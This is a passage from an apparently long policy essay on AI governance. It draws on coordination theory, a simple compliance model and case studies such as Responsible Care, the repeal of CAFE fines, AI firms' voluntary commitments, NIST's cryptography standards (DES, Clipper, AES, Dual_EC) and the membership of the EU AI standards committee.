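Competition between AI developers may or may not resemble that game. If a developer would hold back when it learned that its rival was about to be reckless, because recklessness by both would be disastrous for both, then an official statement of who should do what could influence them. If it would press on regardless, only a change in its costs or rewards would give it a reason to stop. McAdams and Nadler write in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* that the theory applies when the parties have some common incentive to coordinate.

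Governments are good at creating focal points because people hear about laws and a law stands out from other advice. Private bodies can create them too, as MCP shows. An official endorsement loses its effect when there are many others. McAdams gives the example of three rival systems of measurement that each have many endorsements already, so one more changes nothing unless something sets the endorser apart. Companies deciding how to manage AI risk face a similar choice among NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286.

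Once companies have settled on a shared format, the government that chose it can lose interest without doing much damage. The format can also outlast its usefulness, because no company wants to be the first to switch.

### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how penalties, obligation and other companies' behaviour combine. Its numbers are illustrations and do not come from data. Companies' costs of complying range evenly from 0 to *C*, after subtracting any benefit they would get whatever the others did. A company complies if

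*E* + *v* + *bx* ≥ its cost.

Here *E* is the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The company's sense of obligation is *v*, and *x* is the share of companies that comply. A company's gain from others' compliance rises from zero if nobody else complies to *b* if everyone does.

Because costs range evenly, the share of companies whose cost is below a given amount is that amount divided by *C*. The share complying is therefore (*E* + *v* + *bx*)/*C*. That share must equal *x* for compliance to be steady, which gives

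*x* = (*E* + *v*)/(*C* − *b*).

The formula holds while *b* is less than *C*, and *x* cannot exceed 1. The table sets *C* at 10.

| Gain from others' compliance (*b*) | Expected penalty (*E*) | Sense of obligation (*v*) | Share complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 17% |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 100% |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 9 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | Decays towards zero |
| −4 | 3 | 1 | 29% |
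| −4 | 0 | 1 | 7% |

When *b* is 4, removing a penalty of 3 directly causes 30 per cent of companies to stop complying, but compliance eventually falls by 50 percentage points because each company that stops reduces the others' gain from complying. Compliance goes from 67 per cent to 37, then 25, then 20, and settles at 17.

With *b* at 9, every company would keep complying if the regulator abolished the penalty, so the regulator could easily conclude that the standard no longer needed support. But the company with the highest cost, 10, complies only because the gain of 9 and the obligation of 1 exactly cover it. If the sense of obligation also disappears, that company and others with high costs drop out, and compliance falls to a reassuring-looking 90 per cent in the first year, then 81, then 73, and on towards zero.

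A true coordination standard depends less on enforcement. If *b* were 12, everyone would keep complying without penalties or a sense of obligation, as drivers do when they keep to one side of the road.

The last two rows cover a race, where *b* is negative because a company profits more from hurrying when its competitors are cautious. Few companies comply even with a penalty, and hardly any comply without one. I think testing before release is often like this when the first company to launch wins the customers.

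The model assumes that all companies have the same penalty, obligation and gain, and that the three are independent. Neither assumption is quite right. A handful of companies develop the most capable AI, so one company's decision could change *x* a lot, and a fine may change a company's sense of obligation.

### Self-regulation under threat

A government can sometimes get companies to act by threatening to legislate. Héritier and Eckert (2008) studied European environmental policy in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* and found that this threat prompted industries to regulate themselves.

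The threat of legislation applies to the whole industry, but each company decides alone whether to comply. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the industry as a whole often bears the cost when self-regulation fails, which tempts individual companies to free-ride. If a law would cost each company 10, and one company's breach of a voluntary code raised the chance of that law by 20 percentage points, the breach would add 2 to that company's expected costs. In an industry of a hundred companies, where one breach might raise the chance by only one point, it would add 0.1. By this reasoning, threats should work better on the few developers of frontier AI than on most industries, if those developers believe the government would legislate.

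A credible threat of legislation can still fail, as Niclas Meyer found in European intermodal transport, which moves freight between ships, trains and lorries. The European Commission's threat seemed very credible, and public authorities had a good deal of control over the private process, but the threat did not have the effect that the theory predicts. Such a threat may convince companies that they have to agree without helping them decide what to agree on.

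The American chemical industry provides better data on how members of a voluntary scheme behave. Its main trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after accidents had badly damaged the industry's reputation. The worst, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes set no limits on emissions. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases, which a company could arguably meet by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and during the programme's first decade the association never expelled a member for failing to comply.

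King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the reports of toxic emissions that American plants must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted.

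Dirtier companies were more likely to be members of the programme. In two of the four statistical models, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies and plants, partly because that method relies on companies joining or leaving, and few did during the period. They therefore warned against concluding that the programme made members worse, but were more confident that it had not made them improve faster.

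The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Only the comparison with non-members shows that a member would have been wrong to cite its own falling emissions as evidence that the programme worked. AI companies have the same problem when they cite safety work as evidence that their pledges matter.

Joining made a company look responsible and let it argue after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. Members that made little effort got these benefits too, as long as outsiders couldn't tell them from diligent ones.

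Members in the study may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The codes also covered matters that emissions data do not capture, such as emergency planning. The study's models explain little of the variation between companies.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which an earlier study by Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The institute had fewer members, and they competed less with one another. It also had a regulator's backing. It twice gave its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

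Later versions of Responsible Care included compulsory compliance and audits, according to Nick Basta in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*. King concluded in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks, and forums where members can revise the rules. AI companies' schemes already have forums, but impartial checks are much rarer.

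### American carmakers after the fines

The US Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards require each carmaker's fleet to reach an average number of miles per gallon. A company that fell short had to pay a fine or buy credits from one that had done better, such as Tesla (Michigan Public, 2025). In July 2025 Congress cut the maximum fine to $0 but otherwise left the standards in place, according to the law firm Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*. This was close to an experiment on ending enforcement, because it reduced *E* in the model to zero without changing the text.

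Some carmakers had already been paying fines rather than complying. CarSifu's *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* reported that Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, paid $190.7 million in 2024 for missing the 2019 and 2020 fuel economy requirements, after paying nearly $400 million for earlier years. General Motors had paid $128.2 million for 2016 and 2017. For at least some of these companies' cars, the fine was lower than the cost of meeting the standard.

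The fine also set the value of the credits, because no carmaker would pay more for a credit than the fine it avoided. Tesla took in $2.8 billion worldwide from selling regulatory credits in 2024, though that total includes credits under other rules. Ending the fines therefore also removed a reward for beating the standard.

Regulators then cancelled fines going back to model year 2022, according to a letter described in *Trump regulators to zero out fuel economy fines dating to 2022* (Schwab, 2025). Carmakers that had spent money to comply in those years would have been better off ignoring the rules. They now have less reason to take future fines seriously, even if a later Congress restores them.

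Ford quickly cut its commitments to buy credits by nearly $1.5 billion and planned to spend the savings on petrol and hybrid vehicles, according to an article reproduced in Safe Climate Campaign's *Detroits Carmakers to Save Billions in Trump Emissions Rollback* (2025). General Motors' finance chief told investors that the end of the fines "will save us money in 2026 and beyond for sure".

This is weaker evidence about fuel-economy fines than it looks. Ford Authority's *Ford CEO Jim Farley Says Trump Emission Rollback Will Save Money* (2025) quotes him on carbon dioxide credits and reforms still under discussion, so the fuel-economy fine was only part of the cause. Washington had also blocked California's plan to end sales of petrol-only cars. A $7,500 tax credit for buyers of electric cars expired in September, and S&P Global (2025) reported that Hyundai's sales of its two top electric models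 were 55 per cent lower in November than a year earlier. A carmaker shifting back to petrol could therefore have been responding to weaker demand for electric cars.

The experiment was also short, with only five months of zero fines before the administration announced a reset of the standards themselves in December (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Announces the Reset of Corporate Average Fuel Economy*, 2025). Carmakers take years to design a new model, so those five months could change their budgets but not much of what they sold. Marketplace's *Will end of fuel efficiency fines cause automakers to pivot* (2025) noted that many American carmakers also sell in countries with stricter rules, which gives them a reason to keep efficient designs.

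An AI developer can change its testing much faster than a carmaker can change an engine. If a government stopped enforcing a testing standard, the effect could appear in the next release. Developers that sell in Europe would, like the carmakers, still face another government's rules, because the EU's Code of Practice is based on duties that carry fines.

Ford's chief executive also asked for "a single durable national emission standard". Companies that plan years ahead may prefer a moderate rule that lasts to a lenient one the next government could tighten.

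### When a fine weakens the sense of obligation

In the model, a penalty and a sense of obligation are separate reasons to comply, but a penalty can weaken the sense of obligation. The best-known evidence is a field experiment at day-care centres in Israel, published in 2000 by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. Some centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and they kept coming late after the centres dropped the fine. The usual interpretation is that parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy.

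In the model, with *b* at 4, compliance is 17 per cent when the sense of obligation is 1 and there is no fine. If a fine worth 0.5 destroyed the obligation, compliance would fall to 8 per cent. If the government then abolished the fine and the obligation did not return, compliance would fall to zero. A large fine prevents the first fall but not the second. A standard that the government enforced for ten years and then stopped enforcing could therefore have lower compliance than one that was always voluntary.

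This is hard to apply to companies. Parents knew the staff they were inconveniencing, whereas a company usually has lawyers and finance staff who weigh a fine against the cost of compliance from the start. Stellantis probably had little guilt for a fine to erode. But a company's safety engineers may care a good deal about safety, and a legal duty can help them win arguments with colleagues who want to launch early. A fine could strengthen their sense of obligation, and its repeal would take away their best argument.

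### What AI companies did with their promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed on in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming, security, labels for AI-generated content and public reporting. They had no penalties and no process for checking compliance.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording from the commitments themselves. They looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

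The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, and Apple came last with 13. The differences between commitments fit the distinction between coordination and cost fairly well:

- **Labels and watermarks:** Eight of the companies make models that produce images, audio or video, and these averaged 84 per cent, higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of the eight sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body with a shared format for recording where content came from.
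- **Security of model weights:** The average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9 per cent, but the company scores it lists fit 17.)
- **Rewards for outsiders who report flaws:** The average was 34 per cent, and half the companies scored zero.

All 16 companies also reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. All 16 got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they had joined the US government's AI safety consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing information with the government, because only they had agreements that let it test their models. Joining a consortium is a very small burden, and a lighter one than giving a government access to an unreleased model.

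The scores measure disclosure, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Wang and colleagues accept this but note that at least one company disclosed something on every aspect of weight security, so others could probably disclose more. The commitment also made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models.

Some of the promises were too vague to score reliably. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

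The scores cannot show whether the pledges changed anything, because Wang and colleagues had no scores from before 2023 and no comparison group of companies that never signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed two months later, and the researchers suspect that the commitments better suited the first group's existing practices. In Responsible Care the more polluting companies joined, whereas here the most careful may have signed first. Either pattern makes it hard to judge the effect of membership from who joined.

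The evidence also stops on 31 December 2024, three weeks before the administration that had obtained the commitments left office. The commitments remained formally in place after the Biden executive order on AI was revoked, but the scores don't show how well companies kept them under the next administration.

Later pledges were more specific, but companies' record of keeping them is still poor. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one, though publishing a document is among the easiest promises for a company to keep.

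*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that companies did publish against 65 criteria, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers say may be natural for so young a field. They were more worried that the commitments were too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had done it. The study grades only the written commitments, so a company with a strong framework and poor safety practices would score well.

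The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, and no standardised external audits. The audits promised in the White House Accord could eventually fill that gap.

A law with large fines would not solve this problem by itself, because the expected penalty also depends on the chance of detection. In the model, when *b* is 4 and *v* is 1, a fine of 30 with a one-in-ten chance of having to pay gives an expected penalty of 3, and 67 per cent of companies comply. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected penalty is 0.3 and 22 per cent comply, only 5 percentage points more than with no fine.

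## What open drafting and public testing do for trust

An audit can show whether a company followed a standard, but not whether the standard was worth following. The US government's standards for cryptography, the mathematics of protecting data, provide the longest record of how outsiders make that judgment. Federal agencies are supposed to use these standards, but private companies and other governments can ignore them, so whether they adopt them is some indication of whether they trust the government that wrote them.

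They have a particular reason for doubt because the law requires NIST, which writes the standards, to consult the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA has far more cryptographers than NIST and helps to protect American data, but it also breaks codes and intercepts other people's communications. That work would be easier if a widely used standard had a weakness that only the NSA knew about.

In 2014, after a scandal over one standard, NIST asked seven outside experts to review its work. Their individual reports, which cover events as far back as the 1970s, appear in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology.

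### DES and its unexplained changes

A cipher scrambles data with a secret key, a string of ones and zeros called bits. Someone without the key can try every possible key until one works, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try.

NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 after consulting the NSA. DES was based on an IBM cipher called Lucifer, but its key was 56 bits long instead of 128. It also had new S-boxes, the tables that a cipher uses to replace one pattern of bits with another. Nobody explained the changes, and critics suspected that the NSA had weakened the cipher so that it could read people's messages.

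They were wrong about the tables. Academic cryptographers later discovered differential cryptanalysis, an attack that compares how a cipher treats pairs of similar messages, and concluded that the new S-boxes protected DES against it. The shorter key is harder to defend. Steven Lipner, a Microsoft security specialist and one of the seven reviewers, notes that it made DES easier to build into the chips of the time. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and another reviewer, knew of no technical justification and says a 64-bit version would have run just as fast. NIST has no written record of how the bureau reached the decision.

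Users therefore couldn't tell the helpful change from the harmful one, but they adopted DES anyway. Banks protected card PINs with it, and it became the usual cipher in American commercial products. In 1986 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) voted to approve it, although the United States voted against, and ISO later decided not to standardise ciphers. Smid (2021), in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, gives two reasons for DES's popularity. It protected data much better than most alternatives, and a company that used a government-approved cipher could claim to have taken due care. Anyone could also study the algorithm, because the government had published it in full, though not the reasons behind it.

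The critics turned out to be right that the key was too short. In 1997 volunteers with thousands of computers found a DES key in 96 days by trying one key after another. A year later, a purpose-built machine called Deep Crack found one in 56 hours. Searching the same share of possible 64-bit keys would have taken that machine about 20 months. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer and another of the reviewers, worked backwards from NIST's 2013 judgment that 80-bit security was no longer enough. Assuming that computing power had grown at the usual rate, he estimated that 56 bits would have been adequate until 1977, the year DES came out.

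NIST reviewed DES roughly every five years and asked for comments, but organisations that had already installed DES tended to support keeping it. NIST did not withdraw the standard until 2005.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls with DES. Officials feared that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, and the NSA hurriedly designed a replacement, the Clipper chip. The White House announced the chip in April 1993 and adopted it in February 1994, according to EPIC, an American privacy group. NIST issued the underlying standard.

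Clipper used Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. Before each call, the chip sent a copy of that call's key, encrypted so that only the government could read it. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, NIST and the Treasury were each to hold half of every chip's master key and release it if a court approved a wiretap.

To promote the Clipper chip, the government offered to let products that used it be exported freely, at a time when American companies needed an arms-export licence to sell strong encryption abroad. It also promised to buy a large number of AT&T's Clipper telephones, which cost over $1,000 each. Even so, AT&T was the only company to make a complete product, according to Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). The government was AT&T's only major customer, and most of the telephones the government bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according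 to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

NIST tried to answer doubts about the secret Skipjack cipher by letting five chosen experts examine it. They reported no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut, but Smid writes that "few minds were changed". The experts seem to have been right, because when the NSA published Skipjack in 1998, cryptographers considered it a strong 80-bit cipher. But outsiders could not check the experts' work while the cipher was secret.

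Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found a different flaw. The NSA had lent him a related device and agreed that he could publish his findings. The receiving chip would work only if the locked copy of the key passed a check. Because the check was only 16 bits long, Blaze could try random values, about 65,536 on average, until he found one that passed but contained nothing the government could use. A criminal could have done the same to use the NSA's strong cipher without the government being able to wiretap him. This is no criticism of the five experts, who had studied the cipher, but an outsider free to choose his own question found a flaw that the government's reviewers were not looking for.

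Clipper doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, though, because even a fully public design would have given the US government the keys, which foreign customers had good reason to dislike. Jarvis and Martin conclude in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that the decisive argument was the industry's warning that key escrow would hold back its sales abroad. They approached 55 people for interviews and just over a fifth agreed, some with reputations to protect, so the finding is plausible but not firm. Companies did accept spare keys when they held them themselves, buying similar systems that let them recover their own employees' encrypted files.

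### AES, an open competition

By the late 1990s NIST had an ageing cipher, a failed replacement and a reputation for taking the wrong side in the debate over encryption. In January 1997 it announced that it would choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) by public competition. Smid, who led the project, writes that a government-designed algorithm would have struggled to win acceptance.

NIST began by asking for comments on the rules. At a workshop that April, participants agreed on mandatory key sizes of 128 and 256 bits, which publicly settled the question of key length that had caused controversy over DES. NIST then required every entrant to supply a full specification, source code and an analysis of known attacks. It offered no prize money, so the incentives were recognition for the winners and publishable papers for people who attacked the entries.

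Few academic cryptographers came to the workshop at NIST's campus, so NIST held its three later conferences next to events they already attended. NIST received fifteen complete entries from ten countries. At the first conference, in 1998, cryptographers proposed attacks on some of them while the designers were there to answer. By the second, in Rome, researchers had claimed attacks on five. Attendees there filled in a feedback sheet on which designs should go forward. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, got 77 votes in favour and one against. NIST treated the sheet as unofficial, but the five designs with the best scores became the five finalists.

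In October 2000 NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, picked Rijndael and published its reasoning in the *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*. Rijndael's two Belgian designers had beaten the American finalists, including teams from IBM and RSA Laboratories. Choosing a foreign design probably did more for NIST's credibility abroad than any assurance about the NSA could have.

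AES became a federal standard in late 2001 and, in practice, a worldwide one. The US government uses it for classified data, and private companies use it for everything from bank transactions to messaging apps. China is a notable exception, with its own national cipher, SM4.

NIST estimates that the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) brought the American economy $250 billion in benefits between 1996 and 2017, or 1,976 times its cost. NIST's most conservative estimate is 29 times the cost. *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Schneier, 2019) gives the underlying figures as about $251 billion in benefits and $127 million in costs to NIST. Bruce Schneier, who helped design Twofish, one of the losing finalists in the AES competition, said he had "no idea how to even begin to assess" the study's quality (quoted in Financial Cryptography, 2018).

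*The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018) was done under contract to NIST and relies on a survey of encryption users and producers. Its estimated benefit-to-cost ratio rises from 29 to 1,976 when the survey's results are extended to the whole economy. The study estimates the value of AES itself, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the open competition. A good cipher chosen in private might have gained many of the same users.

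### Dual_EC_DRBG, published and still suspect

Keys need to be unpredictable. A computer usually makes them with a generator, which turns a secret number into a stream of random-looking output and updates the secret as it goes. Someone who can predict the output can work out the keys, however strong the cipher is.

In 2006 NIST published a guideline with four approved generators. The NSA had proposed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which uses two published constants, *P* and *Q*. These are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying is easy, but working out which number somebody multiplied by is practically impossible. In simplified form, a generator with the secret number *s* does two things at each step:

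- it outputs *s* × *Q*, with a few bits removed;
- it takes its next secret from *s* × *P*.

An outsider who sees *s* × *Q* can't recover *s*. But suppose that whoever chose the constants first picked a private number *d* and then set *P* = *d* × *Q*. They could multiply the output by *d*:

*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*.

The result gives them the generator's next secret, which lets them predict everything it produces afterwards. Nobody else could find *d* by looking at *P* and *Q*. The generator removes only 16 bits, which gives little protection because a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

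Members of the committee that first drafted the standard, in which NIST took part, knew by 2005 that such a back door was possible. According to Preneel, a NIST employee who asked in 2004 where the constants came from was told that the NSA had said not to talk about it. In 2006 researchers showed that the output was measurably less random than it should be. Discarding more bits of the output would have fixed this and also blocked the back door, because each additional bit discarded doubles the number of possibilities to try. The NSA said this was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that.

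Two cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, drew wide attention to the possible back door in 2007, and Schneier wrote about it in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. One NIST employee later told the reviewers that the agency had asked whether it thought there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one.

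Many cryptographers decided not to use Dual_EC, but official certification encouraged its use. A company could in principle generate its own constants, but the guideline advised using the standard ones, and products needed them to pass the government's tests. NIST knew of nobody who had asked for a certificate with different constants. The state's authority kept a suspect design in products after independent experts had warned against it.

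In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. One described an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC, and later removed the algorithm from the guideline.

### The review and the new rules

Federal law on advisory committees did not let the outside reviewers issue a joint report, so they had to write separately, which usefully showed where they disagreed. Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a back door, but believed that NIST had acted in good faith. Lipner saw no clear sign of a deliberate attempt by either agency. Preneel called NIST negligent and said he had too few documents to decide whether it was complicit. Vint Cerf of Google thought NIST was probably being too hard on itself.

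They broadly agreed on how it had happened. The original committee's drafts were available only to paying subscribers, which kept most cryptographers out. Committees work by compromise and will often accept a harmless-looking proposal from one determined member. NIST then copied much of the result without fully checking it. It had no elliptic-curve specialist at the time, and its staff were stretched across many projects, so they left the subject to the NSA. People raised objections, but NIST answered them informally and kept poor records, so nobody had to resolve them before publication.

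NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the standing advisory body that oversaw the review, told NIST in July 2014 that it could ask the NSA for advice but must be able to reject it. The committee also recommended more in-house experts, open competitions where possible, and better documentation. NIST published its briefing papers for the reviewers, formally replied to the recommendations in a 2015 report, and in 2016 issued new drafting rules based on openness, balance, transparency, integrity and technical merit.

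The rules solve only part of the problem. The committee asked NIST's managers to review the statutory requirement to consult the NSA and seek changes if it caused problems, but NIST cannot change the statute itself. Users who think the NSA has hidden influence over NIST will also want more than a list of principles.

Suspicion spread to standards with no known flaw. NIST's standard for digital signatures recommends a set of elliptic curves for which the NSA supplied the starting numbers. If the NSA secretly knew that one curve in a million was weak, it could have tried starting numbers until one produced a weak curve, then supplied that number. Felten found no evidence of this but could not rule it out. Preneel says most experts believe the curves are sound. NIST could have avoided the argument by choosing the starting numbers in public.

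The scandal did little damage to trust in AES, although the same agency had issued it under the same duty to consult the NSA. Part of the reason is that replacing a cipher built into millions of products is expensive. But cryptographers also had evidence about AES that did not depend on trusting NIST: the designers had explained their choices, years of attacks had failed, and the winning design came from outside the United States.

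### Post-quantum standards and the remaining doubts

A large enough quantum computer could break the methods that computers now use to agree on keys and sign documents. In 2016 NIST opened another international competition, this time for methods that would resist such a computer, and in August 2024 it published the first three standards. Public attacks were as useful as they had been for AES. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist in the signature category, with a weekend's computing on a laptop. Later that year two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, which NIST was still considering, in about an hour.

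The main standard for agreeing on keys, ML-KEM, has spread quickly. Google's Chrome browser uses it, as does Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic. A few large companies made that decision and most of their users never noticed, so the quick spread is weak evidence of restored trust. Those companies also tend to combine ML-KEM with an older method, so that an attacker would have to break both. The older method is based on Curve25519, which came from the academic cryptographer Daniel Bernstein and not from the NSA. The mathematics behind ML-KEM is new enough to justify this precaution, so it doesn't prove distrust of NIST, but it does mean that the companies are not relying on NIST's choice alone.

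Bernstein is also the best-known critic of the competition. He argues that NIST overstated the strength of the smallest version of ML-KEM, though other cryptographers defend NIST's calculation. In 2022 he sued for records of NIST's dealings with the NSA. He had also sued the government in the 1990s over its controls on exporting encryption code and won, as Jarvis and Martin recount. He has an interest in the competition's result, since he worked on several entries. Still, his complaint about the records identifies a limit of open competitions, because everyone could see the submissions and the attacks, but some of the conversations in which officials weighed them stayed private.

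Openness has not persuaded governments that see the United States as a rival, either. China invited proposals for its own post-quantum algorithms in 2025.

### Why an open process persuades

Publishing a standard was not enough to make it trustworthy. NIST published the Dual_EC algorithm without the origin of its constants, invited comments and received accurate ones. But it had no duty to resolve an objection before going ahead, and it lacked staff who could judge whether the objection was right. The AES organisers also had fewer staff than they wanted, but they had persuaded much of the world's cryptographic community to do the checking.

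Tom Tyler's research on fair procedure helps to explain why participants accepted the outcome of the AES competition. Abiri summarises it as showing that people accept decisions more readily, even unfavourable ones, if they have had a say and the authority seems neutral, treats them with respect and explains its decisions. The competition met all four conditions. By the end, the finalists' designers also tended to think that any of the five ciphers would probably be strong enough, which made losing easier to accept.

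Cryptographers also cared whether the cipher was secure, and an open process gives them evidence about that as well as a sense of fairness. These two effects are hard to separate in AES because the people who had a say were also the people attacking the designs. Clipper helps a little in separating them, because five experts reviewed Skipjack in a closed process and reached a correct verdict but convinced hardly anyone. This suggests that a correct answer from a closed process persuades few people, but we can't be sure because people also objected to Clipper's key escrow.

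Abiri proposes three principles for making the rules on AI legitimate, and the cryptography cases fit them unevenly:

- **Integration** means making rules in institutions that a political community already accepts as speaking for it. NIST had legal authority in the United States, but AES won acceptance abroad largely because NIST let foreigners design and judge it.
- **Familiarity** means giving reasons in a form that the audience knows and trusts. NIST did this well for cryptographers, with source code, papers and conferences. The general public had no part in it.
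- **Contestation** means that people can challenge a decision, get an impartial second look and obtain a remedy. Dual_EC's critics had to wait about eight years, and they got their second look because of a leak.

Abiri doubts that a single global arrangement will win recognition in every country. AES won unusually wide recognition, perhaps because nobody had to accept American authority to use it. The cipher was free, and a user in Brazil or Germany could test it without asking NIST for anything. Accepting a rule about which AI models are too dangerous to release requires more deference to whoever sets it.

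He also warns against "ceremonies of consultation without voice", in which an organisation goes through the motions and changes little. Formal procedure has some effect by itself, however. In a study he cites by Fu, Xu and Zhang, orderly legal form made policies seem more legitimate to Chinese respondents, even for online censorship, though cues of fair treatment had a larger effect. A standards body could therefore gain some acceptance from a comment period that it ignores, but Dual_EC suggests that it would lose that acceptance once people found out.

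### Testing AI models in public

An attacker who breaks a cipher can publish the method, and anyone with a computer can confirm that it works. Preneel notes that for ciphers and similar building blocks, the main evidence of security is that many researchers have tried hard to break them and failed.

AI evaluations are harder to open to outside scrutiny. Developers usually keep the weights of their most capable models private, so outsiders can attack the public version but can't remove its safeguards to test the underlying model. Evaluators also have reasons to keep their tests secret. If they publish their questions, the answers may end up in a later model's training data, and a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen could help someone make one. The US government has not published its framework for testing frontier models, so outsiders can't judge the method.

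A poor score on a test of dangerous skills is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the skills or the testers may not have found the right way to prompt it. A small authorised team's failure to find such skills is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than the failure of the world's cryptographers to break a cipher in twenty years.

The AES team faced a version of this problem. Its members worried that the NSA might find a classified weakness in a candidate, forcing NIST to reject the design without saying why. Smid writes that they discussed this with the NSA, found no good solution and went ahead hoping it wouldn't happen. No such case arose. In AI, it could happen every time a test finds that a model can provide dangerous information.

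Some of the cryptographers' methods would still work. Evaluators can publish what they test for, how many questions they ask and what counts as a pass while keeping the questions private. China's GB/T 45654 already works roughly this way. Evaluators could also publish a cryptographic hash of their questions before a test and release the questions once they retire them. Anyone could then check that nobody had swapped the questions after seeing the results, although this wouldn't show that the questions were good.

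Lipner recommended that whenever the NSA makes a classified evaluation of a standard, NIST should also release an unclassified one that reaches consistent results. Each secret report on an AI test could likewise have a public counterpart. Readers could not check that the two agreed, so an outsider would need to see both.

In the Clipper case, the government picked the five experts who examined Skipjack, and their approval changed little. Blaze chose his own question, kept the right to publish and found a serious flaw. This suggests that an AI evaluator would probably earn more trust by giving independent researchers real access, on the same terms, than by appointing a distinguished panel. Developers may not like this, because some of the results will embarrass them, although Blaze said the NSA was "extremely good natured about" his finding.

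AES also had an advantage unrelated to trust. Two computers can exchange encrypted data only if they use the same cipher, so AES largely solved a coordination problem, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities mostly burden the developer that runs them. Open drafting would not change that, but it would make it harder for a developer to justify skipping the tests by criticizing their quality.

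## Who writes AI standards and whom the public trusts

Cryptographers could test the candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard by attacking them, so they had little need to trust the officials choosing between them. Hardly anyone can check an AI safety standard that way. Most people have to judge it partly by who wrote it, and it is hard to find out who wrote the standards behind the EU's AI Act.

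### Who sits on the European committee

CEN and CENELEC, the private associations drafting those standards, don't publish a list of the people on their AI committee, JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, asked the committee's secretariat for one and got no reply. Its researchers then searched LinkedIn for people who called themselves members or whom other people's posts described as members, and added a few from conference pages. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) counts 143 people:

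| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Nearly a quarter of the corporate members worked for American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. All four who worked for Chinese companies were from Huawei.

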